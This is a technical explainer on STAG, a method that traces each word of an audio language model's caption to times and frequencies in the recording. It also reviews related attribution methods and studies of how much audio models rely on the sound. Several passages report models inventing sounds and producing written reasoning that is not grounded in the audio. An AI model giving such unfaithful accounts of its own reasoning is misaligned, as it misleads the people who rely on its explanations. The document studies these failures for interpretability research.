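# Tracing each word of an audio language model's caption to times and frequencies in the sound

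## Audio language models and the problem of explaining a single word

An audio language model is a language model that takes encoded sound as part of its input and outputs text. Given a recording and a request to describe it, the model writes a caption such as "A dog barks while a car passes". Post-hoc attribution traces a trained model's output back to the parts of the input that supported it, without retraining the model. For this caption, the goal might be to find which stretch of the recording supported the word "barks", and which frequencies within that stretch.

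Earlier methods for explaining audio models mostly dealt with classifiers, which pick from a fixed list of labels. Captions are harder to explain because each word has its own probability, which depends on the preceding words as well as the sound. In *What Did the MLLM Hear?*, Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026) proposed Spectro-Temporal Audio Grounding (STAG), which is, to their knowledge, the first method to explain free-form captions word by word in time and frequency together.

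### From waveform to caption

A ten-second clip might contain a car driving past between seconds 1 and 9 and a dog barking once, from 3.0 to 3.4 seconds. Qwen2.5-Omni, an openly available model used in STAG's experiments, would turn this clip into text in several steps. The figures for these steps come mainly from the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025).

The clip starts as a waveform, a list of air-pressure readings. Qwen2.5-Omni works with 16,000 readings a second, so a ten-second clip has 160,000. A short-time Fourier transform cuts this list into overlapping 25-millisecond windows and computes how much energy each window contains at each frequency. A new window starts every 10 milliseconds, which gives about 1,000 for the clip. Each covers frequencies from 0 to 8,000 hertz, which is half the sampling rate and the highest frequency such a recording can carry. Placed side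 by side, the windows form a spectrogram, with time along one axis, frequency along the other and an amount of energy in each cell. The car appears as a long smear near the bottom, and the bark as a short stack of bright marks higher up.

People hear the step from 200 to 300 hertz as far larger than the step from 5,000 to 5,100. The mel scale accounts for this by spacing frequencies according to how far apart they sound. In a common version, a frequency of $f$ hertz lies at $2595 \log_{10}(1 + f/700)$ mels, so the first 1,000 hertz take up about 1,000 mels and the next 7,000 only about 1,840. Qwen2.5-Omni pools the spectrogram into 128 bands on a mel scale, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, to produce a mel spectrogram.

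An audio encoder then compresses the mel spectrogram. Qwen2.5-Omni takes its encoder from an earlier model, Qwen2-Audio. According to *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026), an initial convolution in that model turns an input padded to 30 seconds into 1,500 positions. These pass through 32 layers, and the encoder then averages neighbouring pairs, leaving 750. Each position therefore covers 40 milliseconds, which matches the rate in the Qwen2.5-Omni report. The ten-second clip fills about 250 audio positions, the slots in the language model's input sequence that each hold an encoded slice of the recording. The bark occupies ten of them, numbers 76 to 85.

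The encoder keeps the audio positions in time order, but each position holds one long vector of numbers in which the 128 frequency bands no longer have places of their own. The timing is also less precise than 40 milliseconds would suggest. The encoder started from the weights of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper. *Voxtral* (2025), a report on another model with a Whisper encoder, describes Whisper's layers as using bidirectional self-attention, which lets each position draw on sound before and after it. Qwen2.5-Omni limits this attention to blocks of two seconds, but a position at 2.5 seconds, half a second before the bark, can still carry information about the bark.

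The language model receives audio positions and text tokens in one sequence. A token may be a whole word or a piece of one, and Qwen2.5-Omni has 151,643 regular tokens. At each step the model computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In *From Attention to Semantics*, Sun, Lv and colleagues (2026) express the next token's probability as a function of the system text, the audio positions, the user's request and the part of the caption written so far. A causal mask lets each position use information only from itself and earlier positions. Because the audio precedes the caption, the internal states at the audio positions are the same whichever caption follows.

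In an invented example, only three tokens can follow "A": "dog", "car" and "man", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The model raises $e$ to each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and it writes "dog". An experimenter then erases the bark from the recording, and the scores become 0, 1 and 0. "Car" now leads with 0.58, and "dog" falls to 0.21. If the model generated freely, it would write "A car", and there would be no "barks" to compare with the first run. Teacher forcing avoids this problem because the experimenter feeds in the original caption and reads off the probability of each original token, even where the model would have written a different one. Because of the causal mask, a single pass gives all of these probabilities.

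| Token scored | Text before it | Original clip | Bark erased | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | A | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| barks | A dog | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| car | A dog barks while a | 0.55 | 0.56 | −0.01 |

"Barks" loses much less than "dog", although both words describe the same sound. "Barks" remains a likely continuation of the fixed text "A dog" even when the recording contains no bark. Teacher forcing makes the two runs comparable, but it also preserves the support a word gets from the text before it.

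### Where a word can come from

A correct caption does not establish that the model detected the event it names. The model may have chosen the word based on the audio, the words before it, or patterns learned in training, for instance that captions of street scenes often mention dogs.

In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight audio language models answer questions from text alone, using three benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice items. They ran each model with and without the audio, and also ran the text-only language model it was built on. They left the audio out instead of replacing it with silence as other researchers had, because silence can itself disturb the answers. The table gives the models' average accuracies in per cent.

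| Benchmark | With audio | Without audio | Text-only predecessor | Chance | Share kept without audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6 | 44.6 | 37.4 | 25.0 | 65.1 |
| MMAR | 56.5 | 34.2 | 30.4 | 25.0 | 60.5 |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0 | 36.0 | 29.5 | 25.9 | 72.1 |

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 74.8% on MMAU with the recordings and 48.7% without them. Some questions give away the answer, such as one that asks for the source of the "moo" sound. The finding that models keep 60–72% of their accuracy without audio somewhat overstates how much they get from the text, because random guessing already gets a quarter of the answers right. After subtracting chance from both scores, the models keep 29–45% of their gain over guessing, which is still a lot for a listening test.

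Foo and colleagues also cut each clip into two to five equal pieces and asked the question again about each piece. Of the items that a model got right with the audio and wrong without it, only 3.0–4.2% were counted as needing the whole clip. This is encouraging for attribution, since a map can mark evidence in one short stretch. But an item was counted as not needing the whole clip if the model answered correctly on any one piece, and random guesses among four options on five pieces would produce at least one correct answer about 76% of the time, so the true share is probably higher.

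Unlike a request for a caption, a multiple-choice question gives the model candidate answers. *Don't CLAP* (2026) used a task closer to captioning, in which Qwen2-Audio chose the right caption for a piece of music. The model was right 64.4% of the time from the captions alone and 68.1% of the time with the music. When the captions differed in timbre, adding the music lowered its accuracy from 68.2% to 63.9%. When they differed in lead instrument and the model's text-only choice was wrong, adding the music corrected the choice in only 42% of pairs.

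The best evidence on free descriptions comes from Sun and colleagues, who counted the events that three models invented when describing clips from AudioSet Strong, a collection with annotated sound events. They found that 31.1% of the events Qwen2.5-Omni-7B named were absent from the recording, and that 50.2% of its descriptions contained at least one invented event. On a set of household sound scenes from the DCASE2019 challenge, the share of invented events was 13.4%, so the rate varies considerably with the recordings, and perhaps with how completely annotators labelled them. In one example, Audio Flamingo 3, an open model from Nvidia, mentioned a bleating goat in a clip of flowing water and people talking. Attention to the audio was similar for real and invented events, so checking it would not have revealed that the goat was invented.

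The sounds that models invent tend to fit the scene. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked six models directly whether they heard sounds that were not in the recording. Audio Flamingo 3 wrongly accepted 1.90% of random sounds but 15.63% of sounds that would be expected in the setting, such as a cow in an outdoor recording. Four other models showed a gap in the same direction, but Qwen3-Omni accepted slightly more of the random sounds. *Noise-Aware In-Context Learning for Hallucination Mitigation in ALLMs* (2026) uses the term "prior-driven" hallucinations for captions whose content comes mainly from language habits or common sense.

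Words spoken in the recording can also mislead a model. For *DEAF*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2026) built speech clips in which the words contradict the voice or the background, such as cheerful sentences in a depressed tone. When asked about the speaker's emotional tone, none of the seven models got more than 14.6% right, while guessing among four emotions would give 25%. The models did use the audio, since the misleading words reached them through it, but they used the wrong part of it for the question. Comparing a model's answers with and without sound cannot detect this kind of error, which calls for a map of the parts of the sound the model used.

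The simplest way to explain a word in a caption is to ask the model for its reasons, but those reasons may not be based on the audio. In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested the written reasoning of Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 by altering the recordings. They concluded that the reasoning often matches the final answer without always having a firm basis in the audio. In *Faithful and Grounded Audio Language Models*, a talk on this work, Subakan (2026) gave the example of a model that kept describing a rooster's crow under noise 20 decibels louder than the recording. This example is extreme, since at that noise level Qwen2.5-Omni's reasoning about animal sounds scored an average of 2.45 for similarity to its original reasoning, compared with 4.58 under mild noise, on a scale where identical reasoning scores 5. The reasoning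 therefore usually responds to the sound, but a reader cannot tell from the text alone when it has not.

### What an explanation has to show

Attribution scores each part of the input by how much it supported a given output. For a token in a caption, these scores can fill a relevance map, a grid with frequency bands on one axis and audio positions on the other. If the token is "dog", a reader will want the map to show high relevance where the dog barks, but the model may not have relied on that region.

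Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which for a relevance map means how well it agrees with what they would mark as the evidence. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model relied on. In the invented numbers above, "barks" depends heavily on the word "dog", so a faithful map for "barks" would be rather pale. A map that was bright at positions 76 to 85 would be more plausible but less faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case, because people will act on it.

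Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human labels of the right answer, since an explanation has to work for a model's mistakes too. If a caption mentions a goat that isn't in the recording, no annotator can mark where it bleats, but a faithful map would still show whatever part of the sound contributed to the word. Agreement with annotated sound events therefore measures plausibility. To test faithfulness, researchers can erase the region the map marks and see whether the output changes. This test assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg state without endorsing. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, and argue for measuring degrees of faithfulness.

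The clip with the dog and the car needs both axes of the map, time and frequency. The two sounds overlap between 3.0 and 3.4 seconds, so a profile over time alone would mark the same ten positions whether "barks" depended on the dog or the engine. Frequency can separate them. If most of the car's energy lies below 400 hertz and most of the bark's lies between 500 and 2,000, relevance in the higher range points to the dog. But if the dog barked again at 7 seconds, a profile over frequency alone would not show which bark mattered. Real sounds separate less cleanly than this. Tyre noise also reaches into the range of a bark, so even a full map leaves some doubt.

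STAG takes in the recording, the prompt, the model's caption, and access to the model's internal states and output probabilities. It produces one relevance map per token, with ten frequency bands and a column for every audio position, or about 2,500 cells for the ten-second clip. The values are zero or positive, so a map shows only evidence for a word. The timing comes from vocabulary projection, which measures how strongly the state at each audio position is associated with the word. The frequencies come from removing one band at a time and measuring the fall in the word's probability under teacher forcing. STAG multiplies the two profiles, smooths the result over time, and merges the maps of words that refer to the same event, such as "dog" and "barks". It does not change the model's weights, and Cascone and colleagues applied it to eight publicly available models. It would not work on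 a commercial model that returns only text, because the timing profile depends on internal states that the model's users cannot see.

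## Locating a word in time by vocabulary projection

STAG gets a word's timing from the calculation that language models use to choose each token. After its last layer, a model has one vector, the hidden state, for each position in its input. It multiplies the hidden state at the final position by an output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get a score for every token. Vocabulary projection applies the same matrix at positions where the model isn't choosing a token. At an audio position, the result shows which words score highest at that moment of the recording.

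### The temporal profile

Before writing a caption, the model processes the recording and the request in a single prefill pass. Cascone and colleagues collect the final-layer hidden states from this pass in a matrix $\mathbf{H}$, with one row per position. Multiplying it by the model's frozen output matrix $\mathbf{W}$ gives $\mathbf{Z} = \mathbf{H}\mathbf{W}^{\top}$, which contains the score of every token at every position. To explain the $i$-th token of the caption, they pick out that token's scores at the audio positions and replace the negative ones with zero:

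$$a_i[t] = \max\left(0,\; Z_{\pi(t),\,c_i}\right), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T$$

Here $c_i$ is the token's index in the vocabulary, $T$ is the number of audio positions, and $\pi(t)$ is the place of the $t$-th audio position in the full input. The values $a_i[1]$ to $a_i[T]$ form the token's temporal profile. For the ten-second clip of the dog and the car, each profile has about 250 values. One prefill pass is enough for the whole caption because $\mathbf{Z}$ contains the scores of every token.

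In an invented example, each hidden state has two numbers instead of thousands, and the clip has four audio positions. A car is audible at all four, and a dog barks during the second and third. The output matrix has the row (1, −1) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "car". At the first position the hidden state is (0, 2), so "dog" scores 0 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −2, which becomes zero in the profile.

| Audio position | Sounds | Hidden state | Score of "dog" | Score of "car" | Profile of "dog" | Profile of "car" |
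|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | car | (0, 2) | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | car, bark | (3, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | car, bark | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | car | (1, 3) | −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The profile of "dog" is positive only during the bark, and the profile of "car" covers the whole clip.

### From the logit lens to token activation maps

Vocabulary projection is also called the logit lens, a name from a 2020 blog post about GPT that *AudioLens* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) cites as its origin. For a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ at any layer and position, $\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h})$ gives a probability for every token, where $\mathbf{W}$ is the output matrix. This can produce sensible words well before the last layer because each layer adds its result to a running state instead of replacing it, so an intermediate state is already partly in the form that $\mathbf{W}$ takes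 as input. People who use the logit lens usually look at one position and follow the favoured words from layer to layer, whereas STAG keeps the layer and the word fixed and follows the score from position to position.

That second use resembles class activation maps, a 2016 technique for image classifiers. These classifiers compute a feature vector for each region of an image, average the vectors, and multiply the average by a row of weights for each class. Multiplying each region's vector by the row for "dog" before averaging gives a map of the image. The average of this map is the classifier's score for "dog", apart from any constant term, so each region's value measures its contribution to the score. A language model instead computes a caption token's score from the hidden state at the last text position, and the scores at the audio positions do not add up to it. STAG's temporal profile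 therefore measures how closely each audio position is associated with a word, which may differ from how much that position contributed to the word's score.

*Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts class activation maps to models that describe images. Its Token Activation Map (TAM) starts from the same formula as STAG's profile, with image patches in place of audio positions. Li and colleagues noticed that words already in the text affected the maps of later words. In one photograph, the plain map for "fork" also highlighted regions that belonged to "plate", which the model had written earlier. Across random pairs of tokens, maps tended to be slightly more alike when the tokens were more closely related (a correlation of −0.16 between relatedness and the distance between maps). The correlation strengthened to −0.359 when Li and colleagues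 paired the most closely related tokens.

TAM's first refinement, estimated causal inference, subtracts what a token's map shares with the maps of earlier tokens. Despite the name, it does not involve changing the image or running the model again. Let $A_i$ be the plain map of the current token and $A_k$ the map of an earlier token $k$, from either the prompt or the answer. The relevance $r_i^k$ is the current token's score at the text position of token $k$, with negative scores again set to zero. TAM combines the earlier maps into an interference map, weighting each by its relevance:

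$$E_i = \sum_{k} \frac{r_i^k}{\sum_{m} r_i^m + \epsilon}\, A_k$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If an earlier token is identical to the current one, TAM sets the earlier token's relevance to zero, since otherwise a word would cancel its own map. TAM then subtracts $sE_i$ from $A_i$, choosing $s$ to minimize the sum of squared differences. Setting the derivative of that sum to zero gives $s = (A_i \cdot E_i)/(E_i \cdot E_i)$.

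The four audio positions above show how this subtraction would affect sound. Suppose "dog" is the only earlier token that counts when the model writes "car". The interference map is (0, 2, 1, 0), the plain profile of "car" is (2, 1, 1, 3), and $s$ is 3/5. After the subtraction and the cut at zero, the profile of "car" becomes (2, 0, 0.4, 3). The car was audible throughout, but its profile drops from 1 to 0 and from 1 to 0.4 at the two positions where the dog barks. Two objects in a photograph usually occupy different places, so removing their shared relevance tends to sharpen both maps, whereas two sounds can fully overlap in time. This may be why Cascone and colleagues got better results on audio without the subtraction, which STAG leaves out.

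The second refinement, the rank Gaussian filter, removes isolated bright or dark points. It slides a window of three by three patches over the map, sorts the nine values in each window, and takes a weighted sum in which the median has the largest weight. The value at rank $j$, counting from 0 to 8, has the weight

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(j-4)^2}{2(\sigma/\mu)^2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the nine values. If eight patches have the value 1 and one has the value 10, the mean is 2 and $\sigma/\mu$ is about 1.41. With the weights scaled to add up to one, the outlier has a weight of only 0.005, and the filter returns 1.05. An ordinary average would return 2. STAG also replaces this filter, using Gaussian smoothing over time instead.

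Li and colleagues tested TAM on one-sentence descriptions that Qwen2-VL-2B wrote for 5,000 photographs from the COCO Caption dataset. For words that name objects, they used an automatic threshold to pick out the bright region of the map, then divided its overlap with a hand-drawn outline of the object by the combined area of the two. For words such as "is" and "the", they measured how much of the image stayed below a threshold. F1-IoU is the harmonic mean of the two scores. All figures are percentages.

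| Version | Object words | Function words | F1-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain map | 21.23 | 51.93 | 30.14 |
| With subtraction | 22.41 | 69.03 | 33.84 |
| With filter | 24.82 | 43.34 | 31.57 |
| With both (TAM) | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.1 |

The subtraction mainly reduces noise in the maps for function words and hardly improves the outlines of objects. The filter mainly improves the outlines, and when used alone it makes the function-word maps noisier. The better outlines account for more of the final gain because F1-IoU is a harmonic mean, which depends most on the smaller of its two parts. Combining TAM's object score with the plain map's function-word score would already give an F1-IoU of 35.85. The object overlap is still modest, at 27%.

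The exact form of the filter matters little, since TAM still scored 38.16 with an ordinary Gaussian filter. The weighting in the subtraction matters more. Using a plain average of the earlier maps lowered the total to 35.72, almost entirely because of function words. TAM improved on the plain map in all seven image models that Li and colleagues tried, by 5.45 to 11.01 points on COCO. When they replaced each word's map with that of a random earlier word, the object score fell to 6.2%, so the maps do differ meaningfully between words.

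All of these figures measure plausibility. Li and colleagues chose not to test faithfulness, partly because altering the image changes the text the model generates, which leaves no fixed word to compare. Teacher forcing removes this difficulty, so their objection does not rule out faithfulness tests for audio captions.

### Limits that follow from the formula

STAG's temporal profile depends only on the hidden states at the audio positions and the token's row in the output matrix, so the token's place in the caption has no effect. In "A dog barks, a car passes, and the dog barks again", both occurrences of "dog" have the same profile, which may cover both barks but cannot assign one to each occurrence. The frequencies STAG finds can differ between the occurrences because they depend on the preceding text, but they cannot separate the barks in time either. TAM can produce different maps for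 repeated words because the second occurrence has more earlier tokens to subtract, but STAG dropped this subtraction.

The profile also does not depend on whether the model was confident in a word or wrote it at all. The same matrix $\mathbf{Z}$ gives a profile for "trumpet" in the clip of the dog and the car. If a model writes "goat" when the clip contains no goat, the profile of "goat" will still have peaks wherever the scores are positive, and those peaks alone do not show that the sound led the model to the word.

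The cut at zero creates another problem. Suppose someone adds the same vector $\mathbf{u}$ to every row of the output matrix. At a position with hidden state $\mathbf{h}$, every token's score then changes by $\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{u}$. Converting scores into probabilities cancels this shared change, so the altered model makes exactly the same predictions and writes the same captions, but its temporal profiles are different. The table applies two such changes to the invented example.

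| Vector added to both rows | Profile of "dog" | Profile of "car" | Probability of "dog" rather than "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 1, 3 | 0.02, 0.73, 0.50, 0.01 |
| (0, −1) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.02, 0.73, 0.50, 0.01 |
| (0, 2) | 2, 4, 3, 4 | 6, 3, 3, 9 | 0.02, 0.73, 0.50, 0.01 |

With the first change, the profile shows no evidence for "car" anywhere in the recording, and with the second, "dog" appears as relevant after the bark as at its start. Rescaling the profiles afterwards would not undo these changes, because the added amount varies between positions. A zero in STAG's profile therefore does not mean that the position has no evidence for the word. Training does not determine where zero lies, because its usual objective depends only on the probabilities. Subtracting the average score over the whole vocabulary at each position would cancel any shared vector,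 and ranking the tokens at each position would also remove its effect. Neither remedy guarantees better timing, but with either one, models that behave identically would have the same profile.

Using the last layer is also a problem because the model does not use that layer's states at audio positions when it writes a caption. Information passes from audio positions to the caption through attention, and the attention in each layer draws on states from the layer below. No layer follows the last one, so its output at an audio position goes only to the output matrix, and the resulting scores are not used for the caption. Overwriting the final-layer states at all 250 audio positions would therefore leave the caption unchanged. STAG's profile can still be informative, because the last layer builds on states that the model did use, but a high value is at best indirect evidence that the model relied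 on that part of the sound.

Training may not have prepared the hidden states at audio positions to be projected onto the vocabulary. At a text position, training pushes the final hidden state towards the next token, but at most audio positions the next item is another slice of audio. If a model was trained to predict only text, nothing directly pushed its final states at those positions towards words, and any words that appear there would be a by-product of the weights that all positions share.

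A peak at 3 seconds may also partly reflect sound at other times. The encoder mixes information across time, and the language model's layers also let each audio position draw on all earlier ones. A position at 7 seconds could therefore score highly for "dog" because of the bark at 3 seconds. If this effect is large, profiles will tend to lag behind the sounds they are meant to locate. Experiments are needed to measure its size.

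### What audio positions contain

Several experiments have examined whether the states at audio positions hold recognisable content, and whether that content lies at the right time. Yang and colleagues examined this indirectly, by applying the logit lens to DeSTA2, Qwen-Audio-Chat and Qwen2-Audio-Instruct at the end of prompts such as "The speaker's gender is", where the next token should be the answer. They checked at each layer whether the right label outscored the alternatives, using 500 recordings for each of four attributes: the speaker's gender, language and emotion, and the kind of animal making a sound.

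When Yang and colleagues blocked the final text position from attending to the audio, accuracy fell notably in most cases. The earlier text positions had not gathered enough information to answer, so the final position was still drawing on the audio positions directly, which supports looking for evidence there. The results give less support for reading only the last layer, because in recordings that a model got wrong, the right answer often peaked at an intermediate layer and then faded. When DeSTA2 was recognising animals, adding an earlier state back five layers later improved accuracy by 16.3% in relative terms. However, these readings come from text positions, and the states at audio positions may develop differently.

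Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*. They applied the logit lens to the audio positions of Qwen3-Omni, a 48-layer model, using 140 clips with multiple-choice questions. For each answer option, they found the best rank its first token reached at any audio position within a band of layers, and counted the best-ranked option as the model's implicit answer. They then repeated the test with the same questions and options, but replaced each clip with another of the same category or with silence. The table gives percentage accuracy, balanced over the answer options. Guessing would score 25%.

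| Layers | Real clip | Mismatched clip | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 41.0 | 31.8 | 38.0 |
| Middle (17–38) | 40.0 | 32.2 | 21.8 |
| Late | 48.9 | 26.3 | 34.7 |

The audio comes before the question, so the states at the audio positions cannot reflect the wording of the options. The lens nevertheless favours some words whatever the recording, which would explain why silence scores above chance in the early and late layers. Fan and colleagues emphasise the middle layers, where silence drops to chance but the real clip does not. But silence also fills fewer audio positions, which gives each option fewer opportunities to reach a good rank. The mismatched clips are a fairer comparison because they fill nearly as many positions as the real ones. Measured by the difference between real and mismatched clips, the sound matters most in the late layers, at 22.6 points compared with 7.8 in the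 middle. This is encouraging for STAG because it suggests that late states contain readable content from the recording.

Fan and colleagues tested whether the model uses that content. They took ten clips for which the model answered correctly with the audio but incorrectly when they set the audio features to zero. They then copied the states at the audio positions from the successful run into the failed one, one band of layers at a time. Copying the early layers restored the right answer in all ten clips, copying the middle layers in nine, and copying the late layers in none. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the model's structure, which implies that by the last layers the text positions have already collected the audio information they use.

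The readable content is also sparse. In the clips that Fan and colleagues examined closely, between 4% and 30% of audio positions carried the relevant concept, and a position picked at random often decoded to noise. Even with the real recording, the right answer had a median rank of 2,297 among 152,064 tokens. A word's profile may still be useful, because STAG compares the word's scores across positions and does not need it to rank first at any of them. But with so few readable positions, a sound lasting several seconds may produce only a few isolated peaks, which helps explain why smoothing is useful.

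Although the recordings and questions were in English, 38.5% of the top-ranked words in the middle layers were Chinese. On a clip of birdsong, the lens ranked a Chinese word for birds first. STAG projects only onto the exact token in the caption, so for "bird" it would miss evidence that appears under the Chinese word or under "Birds". Related ideas can also appear without any corresponding sound. On a clip of a skateboard, the Chinese word for skiing rose in the ranking for several layers and then fell. A high score for a word can therefore reflect an association with some other sound.

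Swapping recordings can show that the content comes from the sound, but not that it lies at the right moment. In *From Semantics to Readout*, Ma, Sang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Qwen2-Audio to say when an event occurs, and compared the states at audio positions before and after training. The training changed only the language model, not the encoder. It raised the average overlap between Qwen2.5-Omni's predicted intervals and the annotated ones from 0.37 to 0.68.

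To find the positions most closely tied to an event, Ma and colleagues compared each audio state with the model's own internal states for the event's name, rather than using vocabulary projection. They selected the 20 best-matching positions in each clip. On average, 60.3% of these were the same before and after training, compared with 8.1% for positions chosen at random. The original model therefore already had event-related content at specific positions, and training mostly improved its ability to use that content. This overlap doesn't show that the positions are correct, because the two versions share an encoder and most of their weights and could easily share the same errors.

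In a second test, Ma and colleagues used the annotations to train a simple classifier to decide from a single audio state whether its position fell within the annotated interval. At the layer they selected, the classifier ranked a random position inside the interval above a random position outside it 58.7% of the time in the original model. A classifier given only the position's distance into the clip scored 51%, and guessing would give 50%. The 58.7% result looks weak partly because the classifier was not given the question. A clip produces the same audio states whether the question is about the dog or the car, so the classifier could not be right about both events at positions where their intervals differed. STAG's task is easier in this respect because the formula specifies the word.

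Ma and colleagues also inserted single audio states into a text prompt for naming the sound. In a selected example, a person laughs from 6.88 to 10.02 seconds, and the original model output "laugh" when given a state from 8.78 seconds. Such readable states were scattered in the original model but became much more common after training. Exchanging states between the original and trained models showed that training had mainly improved the later layers' ability to read them.

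In the trained version, the states within an interval also affected the answer. Ma and colleagues removed what layer 16 had added at the audio positions inside the model's predicted interval. This made the timing clearly worse in 39% of 100 cases, compared with 13% when they removed the same number of additions at random positions. Removing the additions at every audio position made it clearly worse in only 32%, so the effect does not simply grow with the number of additions removed. This model was trained to report times, and ordinary captioning may depend on other states.

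Models may not keep the timing of an event at the audio positions for long. Primus and Widmer (2026), in *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models*, made pairs of ten-second recordings that contained the same two sounds in opposite orders. They asked Qwen3-Omni, MOSS-Audio and Audio Flamingo Next whether one sound came before or after the other. While a model processed one recording, they replaced some of its internal states with those from the other, and measured how far its answer moved towards its answer for the other recording. In the early layers, replacing the audio states had a strong effect and replacing the text states had little. In the intermediate layers, replacing the audio states had less effect, and replacing only the states at the names of the sounds in the question changed the answer substantially. In later layers, replacing the state at the last text position had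 the most effect.

The states at these names encode time only roughly. From the state at an event's name, Primus and Widmer could estimate the event's midpoint in a 30-second recording with an average error of 3.5 to 4 seconds. Always guessing the middle of the recording would give an average error of about 7.5 seconds if the events were evenly spread. When they shifted these states along the direction that represented time, 70.7–84.2% of the answers that initially disagreed with the shift flipped between "before" and "after". The same shifts did not consistently change the models' estimates of exact starting times, which suggests that the models use a separate mechanism for those estimates.

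STAG gets its timing from the order of the audio positions, so it does not rely on the model's ability to tell when sounds occur. A model that is poor at saying when a dog barked could still have a clear peak for "dog" at the right position. Captioning also differs from the task that Primus and Widmer studied, because a caption request does not name any sounds to which the model could attach a time. However, in both their results and the copying experiment on Qwen3-Omni, the audio positions influenced the answer mainly in the early and middle layers, while STAG takes its timing from the last layer.

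## Attention, gradients and relevance propagation as sources of timing

Information from the recording reaches the caption through attention, so the attention weights are a natural source of timing for each word. Eight of the ten methods that Cascone and colleagues compared with STAG use these weights, gradients, or a backward pass that distributes a word's score over the input. Each gives one value per audio position and none for frequency, so they can be compared with STAG only on timing.

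### Attention and rollout

When a model predicts a token, every attention head compares a query vector $\mathbf{q}$ from the latest position with a key vector $\mathbf{k}_j$ from each position $j$ up to that point. With vectors of length $d$, the weight on position $j$ is

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{k}_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{k}_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

The head then multiplies each position's value vector by its weight and adds up the results. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B has 28 layers with 28 heads each, so every token has 784 sets of weights. A raw-attention profile averages across these sets at each audio position.

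The model computes these weights before it chooses the token, so "dog" and "car", which compete to follow "A" in the earlier example, would have the same attention profile. A large weight can also have little effect. If a head puts half of its weight on a value vector close to zero, that vector adds almost nothing to the model's state.

In the upper layers, an audio position already holds information from earlier positions. Attention rollout, a 2020 method, tries to follow this information back to the input. For each layer it averages the heads into one matrix $\mathbf{A}_\ell$ and adds the identity matrix $\mathbf{I}$, which represents what each position carries over unchanged. It then multiplies the layers together:

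$$\mathbf{R} = \tilde{\mathbf{A}}_L \cdots \tilde{\mathbf{A}}_2 \tilde{\mathbf{A}}_1, \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{A}}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{A}_\ell + \mathbf{I})$$

The row of $\mathbf{R}$ for the position that predicts the token gives the profile.

The causal mask skews this product towards the start of the input. Suppose a sequence has four audio positions followed by one text position, and every position spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. After one layer, the text position's weight on each audio position is 0.10. After two layers, the weights are 0.21, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.12, and after 28 layers more than 99% of the weight is on the first position. Real attention is less even, but the weight in a rollout can only stay in place or move to an earlier position, so a product of many layers tends to favour early sounds.

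### Gradients

A gradient measures how much a token's score would change if some number inside the model changed slightly. Gradient-weighted rollout multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero, and averages over the heads before combining the layers. In a common version, the matrix for layer $\ell$ becomes

$$\tilde{\mathbf{A}}_\ell = \mathbf{I} + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\left(0,\; \mathbf{G}_{\ell,h} \odot \mathbf{A}_{\ell,h}\right)$$

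where $H$ is the number of heads, $\mathbf{G}_{\ell,h}$ contains the gradients of the token's score with respect to the weights of head $h$, and $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. Weights that do not raise the word's score drop out, so "dog" and "car" can have different profiles even when they compete for the same place in the caption.

Grad-CAM applies gradients to hidden states. Let $s$ be the token's score, $h_{jk}$ the $k$-th number in the hidden state at position $j$, and $n$ the number of positions. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over positions and uses the averages as weights:

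$$g_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial s}{\partial h_{jk}}, \qquad a[t] = \max\left(0,\; \sum_k g_k\, h_{tk}\right)$$

Li and colleagues, who developed TAM, argue that Grad-CAM at the last layer of such a model is equivalent to the plain projection map. The output matrix turns a hidden state directly into scores, so the gradient is proportional to the word's row in that matrix.

This argument depends on which positions Grad-CAM averages the gradient over. The token's score depends only on the final hidden state at the last text position, where the gradient equals the word's row, so the final-layer gradient is zero at the audio positions. If the average covers the whole sequence, the weights are the word's row divided by $n$, and the profile is the plain projection divided by $n$. If it covers only the audio positions, the weights and the profile are zero. In the invented example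 with four audio positions, the plain profile for "dog" was 0, 2, 1, 0. If we add one text position, averaging over all five positions gives 0, 0.4, 0.2, 0, and averaging over the audio positions alone gives four zeros.

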